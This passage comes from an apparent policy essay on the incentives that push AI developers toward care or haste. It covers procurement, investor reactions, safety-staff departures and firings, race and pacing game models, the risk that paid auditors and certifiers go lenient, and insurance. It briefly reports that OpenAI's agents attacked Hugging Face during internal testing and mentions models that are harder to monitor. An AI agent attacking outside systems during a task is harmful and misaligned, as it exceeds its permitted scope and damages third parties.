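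The Pentagon appears to have punished a developer for restraint. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Those restrictions would mostly have protected people other than the buyer. Government purchasing can therefore push developers to be more or less careful, depending on what the government wants from the product.

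Investors respond to some AI failures, though not necessarily to danger. In February 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement, as Reuters reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. The mistake mattered commercially because it suggested Google might be falling behind in AI. Investors with that worry may want a company to move faster, and have no obvious reason to reward a delay for safety testing.

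Courts and governments have reacted to more serious harms. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and an injunction. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. The risk came from OpenAI's internal testing, so there was no product that customers could have refused to buy.

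### What staff can do

Employees may be better placed than customers to punish this kind of carelessness, because they see risks before release and many care about strangers. Researchers' careers give some support to Amodei's argument that recruits reward good practices. About half of OpenAI's safety staff left in the few months before August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and two prominent researchers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, went to Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a specialist in training new models, made the same move in 2026. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* that Coxon chose Anthropic because it was known for its work on safety.

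Losing an employee hurts a developer most when that person was helping it build more powerful models. If safety researchers leave, a careless developer loses people who might have objected to its plans, and it may not slow down. OpenAI has remained a leading developer since safety researchers left it in 2024.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic too, in September 2026. He thought its safety efforts were earnest, but had concluded that no company could safely build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. An employee who leaves the industry for this reason gives no developer an advantage over another. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a week in February when at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When the leading developers all lose staff at the same time, none of them necessarily falls behind the others.

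Resignations can have more effect through politics. Coxon's posts explaining his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited his concerns while promising a bill to pause AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention that grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

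Employees who stay can also speak out, but Transformer notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and that they could lose lucrative payouts. Employees who report a concern internally can still face retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, the US financial regulator, showing that 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported a problem inside their company.

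### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's researchers.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of them had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company has not disclosed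 the specific violations.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says that communicating with METR was part of his job. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

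Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, which it failed to do. They say she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking a story to the press about models that are harder to monitor.

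Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence. A company needs to protect secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle information. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could also cite confidentiality as the reason for the dismissals.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues say their former co-workers are now afraid to speak, though they are not neutral witnesses. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may well decide to tell an auditor less. This would weaken every other form of reputation, because customers, investors and journalists depend on insiders for much of what they learn about a developer. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo shared with NPR, OpenAI said that it "strongly" agreed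 with their recommendations and that it did not fire people for raising concerns.

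## Whether rivals can hold each other to restraint

Like customers, investors and staff, rivals can punish a careless developer. Rivals do this by becoming careless themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of such retaliation can keep both sides cooperating if they expect to meet again.

Suppose two developers run the race game over and over, perhaps once for each generation of models, with p = 0.6. Each takes care until the other cheats, and then skips precautions in every later race. A cheat gets 61 instead of 51 in the first race, a gain of 10. In every race after that it gets about 31 instead of 51, a loss of 20. If a developer gives each race a weight of δ relative to the one before, those later losses are worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today. They outweigh the gain if

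δ ≥ (61 − 51)/(61 − 31),

or about one third.

Most companies care about next year's earnings much more than that. But δ also depends on how likely another race is, and there won't be one if the winner's lead lets it shut its rival out for good. Even a perfectly patient developer will cheat if it thinks this race is more than about two thirds likely to be the last. If both developers know which race is the last, the threat of punishment fails in every race. Nobody can punish cheating after the last race, so both cheat in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the race before, and so on back to the first.

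Slow detection weakens the threat too. If a rival takes k races to detect cheating, the condition becomes δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1/3. A developer with δ = 0.8 will keep its word if its rival would notice cheating within four races, but one with δ = 0.5 will do so only if its rival would notice after one.

Unlike a fine or a lost contract, retaliation punishes unsafe development with more unsafe development, so the public bears part of the risk if a developer carries out the threat. The threat also doesn't help when two developers are already careless, since neither gains by being the first to become more careful.

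### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study a race with no finish line, in which two developers can respond to each other at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both developers are at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold.

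Pacing here means rising with the threshold at speed g, so developers slow down without stopping. To see when they would both prefer this to racing, suppose they start level, exactly at the threshold. A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a hazard λ. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no hazard. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is then worth

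- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that developers give up by pacing. If the hazard rises during the race, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

Suppose g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, with time measured in years. Profits grow by 4 per cent a year if both developers race and 2 per cent if both pace, so both prefer pacing if the effective hazard is at least 2 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, pacing is worth about 33 times current annual profits. Racing is worth 50 times those profits if the hazard is 1 per cent a year, but only 17 times if it is 5 per cent. If AI profits grow much faster than this, developers will accept a much higher hazard. With α − β at 0.4, they would prefer pacing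 only if the hazard were 20 per cent a year or more.

### When each developer would keep to the pace

Preferring that everyone paces is not the same as being willing to pace. That depends on what a developer can gain by acting alone, which gives three regions of risk. The last column takes α as 0.10 and β as 0.06:

| Effective hazard | What is stable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing | Below 2% a year |
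| Between the two cutoffs | Both | 2% to 5% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 5% a year |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of payoffs because a developer that races while its rival paces faces the same hazard as if both were racing, and earns at least as much. So if racing together is worth more than pacing, nothing the rival does can deter it from racing.

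The upper cutoff is higher because slowing down is much less worthwhile when the rival never slows. The leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α in its own profits, while its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. In return it gets only a period without danger, which ends when the rival catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a developer with a small lead would earn about 1.5 per cent less by pacing until its rival drew level than by racing from the start.

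Between the cutoffs, developers are in something like an assurance game. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is also stable, so carrying it out would be in each developer's interest. The size of this region depends on how much rivals hurt each other. If α were 0.30 and β 0.26, developers would still prefer pacing at 2 per cent, but constant racing would stay stable up to 15 per cent.

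Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs would halve. Restraint is harder when developers start too far above the threshold, because they then have to pause until safety catches up, while still exposed to the existing danger. In the example with a constant hazard of 3 per cent, two evenly matched developers would wait up to about six years, but would race if safety needed longer.

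The result is encouraging, but it relies on both developers knowing where the threshold is, which no real developer does. The model also has no decisive prize, so each developer can always punish the other later for cheating. In Gan's model, developers do compete for a prize, and they generally need a common rule to slow them down. On the other hand, the developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about their own profits, and would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about harm to the public.

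### Progress that rivals can't see

A developer can respond to a rival only once it knows what the rival has done, and AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag before each developer sees the other's progress. A developer that cheats can race unseen during the lag, and it keeps the lead it builds even after its rival starts racing too. With g = 0.5, a lag of one year gives the cheating developer a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

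The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last. These figures use the same numbers as before, with a constant hazard above the threshold:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag if α = 0.10 and β = 0.06 | Longest lag if α = 0.30 and β = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 1.1 years | 3 months |
| 2.5% a year | 5.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 3% a year | 11.8 years | 2.3 years |

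A lag matters most when rivalry is fierce and the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Pacing can last however long the lag is if the danger is above the upper cutoff, but no amount of openness makes it last if the danger is below the lower one.

Evaluators working inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on AI systems before release, informing rivals as well as the public. The model probably understates the need for these evaluators because it assumes that a hidden AI system endangers nobody until its release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

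*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers a starker choice, in which a developer that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends when both developers have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they never go past a certain level of technology, because a developer that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

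If the news travels slowly enough, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. How slow it has to be depends on what they stand to lose. In one example, a developer can expect a payoff of 10 if both stop now and about 1.2 if neither ever does. Endless racing is stable only if the news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, even though a race would cause a disaster within about one period. Survival is worth so much in this example that a developer gains by stopping first even if there is only a small chance that the other will respond in time.

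Faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help if developers distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival might never stop, whatever anyone else does. With the same numbers, and only about an 8 per cent chance that the rival is willing to stop, two willing developers can still agree to stop at the same moment if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each prefers to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods. A developer can then risk stopping first, because a willing rival will follow quickly. Somewhat better monitoring could therefore be worse than none, at least between developers that barely trust each other.

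### How people play the race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how real people respond to each other when they have the chance. Each pair played a short version of the race game for a prize of 100. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings. The risk rose with a player's share of careless moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment. The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later, after people had not behaved as expected.

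Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report what an evolutionary model of the same game predicts if players mostly copy whichever strategies earn more:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Careless moves, from the second round on | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People were significantly more careless when the maximum risk was 10 per cent than in the other two treatments, whereas in the model carelessness falls most between 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce people's behaviour by assuming that players choose much more randomly, but they picked that level of randomness to fit the data.

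The rules may explain some of the carelessness. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always careful can expect 59 each. If one of them makes a single careless move, it wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99. The risk of losing everything discourages constant carelessness but not a single careless move. Only the other player can discourage that, by responding with a careless move of its own.

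Players seemed to respond to each other's carelessness. The odds of a careless move were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just made one. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because two reckless players will make many careless moves even if neither is reacting to the other. In a comparable analysis that allowed for such differences, the estimated effect fell by more than half, to just short of statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker still, since the effect was significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the main analysis. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict how they played.

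These players had repeated rounds and a clear view of what the other side had done, which are the conditions the theory requires for restraint. More than half their moves were still careless. But they couldn't talk or make promises, and each player's carelessness could ruin only that player, so the experiment doesn't test whether the risk of a shared disaster would hold them back.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of careless moves ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The models had no common strategy, and may not all have kept track of the game. An older and smaller model, tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. Simulations like this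 are therefore a poor guide to what companies would do.

### What the leaders of AI companies say

Several leaders of AI companies have described their situation in ways that fit these models. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, in remarks that Fudenberg and Koh quote. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

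The calls became more public over the summer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a July statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Within nine hours the heads of three rival efforts had backed him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

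This agreement doesn't show which game they think they are in, because even in a prisoner's dilemma every developer would prefer all of them slowing down to none of them doing so. A better indication is what each would do if it were sure its rivals had slowed. Hassabis's answer at Davos comes closest to addressing this, and it suggests an assurance game. Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in an assurance game need only confidence that the others will slow down.

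Amodei's later proposals would address both possibilities. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators and a speed limit among the principles for legislation. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. The evaluators could give rivals confidence in each other, while the speed limit would restrain a developer that wanted to cheat.

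The leaders' statements are also weak evidence of what they would do. A developer that planned to keep racing would still gain if its rivals slowed down, so it has good reason to praise restraint. It might also want rules that keep smaller competitors out. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

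That test is too harsh, because a sincere developer in an assurance game might also refuse to go first. If antitrust law allows it, a fairer test would be whether a developer offers to slow by a stated amount if named rivals do the same, and lets outsiders check. Making the offer would carry little risk for a sincere developer, but the checks might expose one that meant to cheat.

According to Berkowitz, Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do. The delay is costly, which makes it better evidence than a post on social media, but it doesn't slow the development of models.

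Even a sincere agreement among these companies would restrain them only as long as they stayed ahead of everyone outside it. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project thinks that isn't enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

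## Whether certifiers stay strict when developers pay them

An audit can reassure a developer's customers and rivals only if the auditor would have reported bad news. Under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a client. Credit rating agencies are similarly paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Carl Levin compared this arrangement to a sports team "paying the salary of the referee", in a statement released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

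### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

Even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier without competitors may profit most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

Suppose buyers would pay from 0 to 100 for a model, depending on its safety, and developers are spread evenly over this range. The certifier sets a standard that nearly every developer meets. Buyers then assume the worst about an uncertified model and pay nothing for it, while a certified model is worth 50 to them on average. The certifier can therefore charge almost 50, and nearly every developer will pay.

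If the certifier instead measured and published each model's exact quality, only the better half of developers would pay. A formula in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) gives a most profitable fee of 25 if checking costs nothing, which averages 12.5 across all developers. The certifier therefore earns about four times as much by revealing almost nothing.

This example takes each developer's quality as fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information about it to give them a reason to invest in quality. According to *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), certification then raises quality, but not as much as full information would.

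Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. In models where certifiers can lie or clients can hide bad results, competition tends to make matters worse.

### When future fees outweigh a bribe

Strausz studies a certifier that can sell a false certificate. In the example with exact measurement and a fee of 25, a developer with a worthless model can sell it uncertified for 25, because that is the average value of uncertified models. A false top certificate would let the developer charge 100, so it would pay a bribe of up to 75. Buyers discover the fraud once they use the model, and never trust the certifier again.

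If the certifier gives each new developer a weight of δ relative to the one before, it stays honest when

12.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 75.

At δ = 0.9, a single certifier's future income is worth 112.5, so it refuses the bribe. If two certifiers share the market equally, each has only about 56 to lose and would accept. Strausz concludes that honest certification favours a single certifier with high fees, which may have to exceed what an ordinary monopolist would charge.

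The same reasoning explains why a developer might buy a certificate instead of relying on its reputation. A certifier that cheats for one client risks the income from all of them, while a developer that lies about its model risks only its own future sales.

A client can bribe a certifier with favours instead of cash. Strausz mentions the allegation that Enron gave its accounting firm, Andersen, lucrative extra work in return for approving its false accounts. If such favours are worth only half as much to the certifier as they cost the client, the largest bribe falls to 37.5, and two competing certifiers would both refuse it. Banning auditors from selling other services to audit clients removes this temptation, but Strausz warns that it also removes income that the auditor would lose by cheating.

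Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. A careless AI developer might go years without a serious accident, in which case nobody would learn that its certificate was false. If buyers discovered only half of false certificates, even the single certifier's expected loss would fall to about 56, and it would take the bribe. A certifier's reputation should therefore be a better safeguard against faults that customers notice quickly than against rare catastrophes.

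### Shopping for a favourable result

Developers can also obtain misleading certificates from honest certifiers. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and each certifier passes 80 per cent of careful developers and 20 per cent of careless ones. A developer that fails tries another certifier, whose errors are independent of the first one's, and publishes a result only if it passes.

| Certifiers available | Careful developers that get a pass | Careless developers that get a pass | Chance that a certified developer is careful |
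|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 96% | 36% | 73% |
| Four | 99.8% | 59% | 63% |

With four certifiers, taking care raises a developer's chance of getting a pass by only 41 percentage points. In the earlier example of a bank buying a model, care could be profitable only if it raised that chance by at least 50 percentage points.

If developers had to publish every result, a second certifier would help buyers instead. A developer with two passes would be 94 per cent likely to be careful, and one with a pass and a fail would be 50 per cent likely.

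*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both this kind of shopping and the temptation to inflate ratings. In the model, a company sees its proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it, so an agency earns nothing from a bad rating. The agency inflates ratings when its fee is larger than its expected loss of reputation, which is the probability that investors catch it multiplied by the value of its future business.

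In the model, some investors understand this conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose bad ratings. They also inflate ratings more for clients that bring them a lot of business. Investors are often worse off with two agencies than with one, because a company can shop between them for a higher rating. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) likewise finds more inflation under competition than under monopoly.

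Lizzeri gets the opposite result partly because certifiers in that model commit in advance to what they will disclose. Competition between AI certifiers is therefore more likely to help if they must publish whatever they find.

Bolton and colleagues propose that companies pay for a rating before they see it, and that agencies publish every rating. In their model, paying in advance removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, and mandatory publication stops companies from hiding bad ones. But an agency that has already been paid may do careless work, so they also want regulators to examine agencies' methods.

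### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had valuable reputations, but they still approved many bad securities. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The final report of the commission, the official US inquiry, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, in 2006 later lost that rating. Levin's statement puts the historical expected loss on AAA investments at under 0.05 per cent.

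Credit rating agencies relied on a few large clients for much of their business. Bolton and colleagues cite the US financial regulator's finding that 12 firms arranged 80 per cent of the deals in a sample of risky mortgage securities. A certifier of frontier AI would have even fewer potential clients, and losing one could cost it a large part of its income.

The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also blamed the law. Banks, insurers and pension funds had to hold highly rated assets, which increased the pressure for high ratings. Congress had barred the regulator from examining the substance of the rating agencies' methods. An AI certificate that brings legal protection could create similar pressure, so a government that rewards certificates needs the power to check how certifiers award them.

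Investors lost less money than the downgrades suggest. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig put total losses on privately issued mortgage securities at about 6.5 per cent of their value before the crisis (described in World Economic Forum, 2018). They found that AAA securities backed by subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers, did fairly well by comparison. Some of the ratings may therefore have been less wrong than they looked. The agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, so we can't tell from this history how much of the failure came from who paid them.

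### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence on this question. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors.

Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The regulator licensed auditors, recertified them every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. No auditor could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently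 not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
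- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end, engineers also checked some factories under the old system to see how truthful their auditors had been. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

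Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings.

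The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close factories, or cut off their electricity or water, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

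The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

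### Choosing and paying AI auditors

AI auditing resembles Gujarat's old system in some ways but has fewer rules. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to ignore a major risk or assess safeguards it had helped design. Desai's company sells AI audits and might gain from rules that kept out less established competitors, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

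Most proposals for licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would let developers choose and pay their own verifier. Supporters think IVOs would be kept honest by licensing, competition, shared methods and concern for their reputations. AI Frontiers objects that the financial incentives could still make them lenient.

Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they risked losing their licences. Under the old system, nobody routinely repeated their measurements. Licensing an IVO would have more effect if the government also repeated some of the IVO's work without warning.

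Shared testing methods would make it harder for developers to shop for the assessor with the easiest test, but AI has few such methods so far. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, reports having to define good performance with every client. This can make a test more relevant, but it also lets the client influence the standard. Chowdhury calls it "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator at present. These doubts deserve some weight because they go against Chowdhury's commercial interest.

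Developers could adopt much of the Gujarat system without a law. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign their auditors and allow a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. A developer that gave up the choice of its auditor would also give stronger evidence that it is careful than one that hired a friendly firm, because a careless developer would have more to fear from an auditor it didn't choose.

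Auditors would need longer assignments than in Gujarat, since it takes time to understand a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditing. Measuring auditors' accuracy would also be harder. Two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar results. If the teams' pay depended on agreeing, each might report what it expected the other to say. Repeat checks would work better for definite facts, such as whether the model an auditor tested is the one customers use, or whether a safety filter blocks a given set of requests.

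### Making the assessor pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk loses money if it judges wrongly. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage, and a careful one has a 0.5 per cent chance. Leaving out running costs, an insurer has to charge the careless developer $20 million a year and the careful one $5 million to break even. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for a careful one can expect to lose $15 million a year, while a certifier that makes the same mistake keeps its fee. The careful developer saves $15 million a year in premiums, so it gains from any precautions that cost less than that.

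An insurer with many clients may also pay for safety work that none of them would fund alone. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any one owner does. An insurer of several AI developers could similarly gain from research that made all their models safer.

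However, Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make companies account for the harm they cause unless courts can hold them liable for it. If the law doesn't make a developer pay for some kind of harm, its insurer has no reason to charge for that risk.

Insurers also have to know what they are insuring, but they often can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't reliably verify their clients' security. AI insurers would therefore still need auditors, but the auditors could work for a company that loses money when they miss something. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. According to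 Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their cover for mistakes made by AI.

The largest and rarest disasters are the hardest to insure. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a careful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over ten years, the careless developer has a 99 per cent chance of no disaster and the careful one a 99.9 per cent chance, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a developer is careful.

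Even an insurer that knew the odds would charge only for what it might have to pay. If the policy covered $10 billion, the less careful developer would pay a premium of $10 million a year and the careful one $1 million. The careful developer would save $9 million a year, while its care would reduce the expected damage to society by $900 million a year.

Catastrophe bonds could raise more money than ordinary insurers can offer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers pay investors to put up cash in advance, which the investors would lose if a defined AI disaster occurred. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. Regulators could require a minimum amount, as they require nuclear plant operators to have liability cover. In one example, though, investors would have to put up $1 trillion to make a developer bear the full cost of its risk.

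## What voluntary schemes achieved in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and makers of electrical goods have run voluntary safety schemes for decades. Economists have measured the effects of some of these schemes by comparing members with similar companies that stayed out.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found that such codes arise only in industries that, like chemicals, the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

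The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, and all of them had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code specified activities but set no targets for their results. For example, it required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how large they should be. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) points out that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

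Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Supporters expected members to learn from each other and to embarrass laggards in closed meetings of chief executives. Sceptics expected dirty companies to join for the good name and then do less. King and Lenox tested these predictions with government records of toxic releases from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

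Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Once the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

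The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

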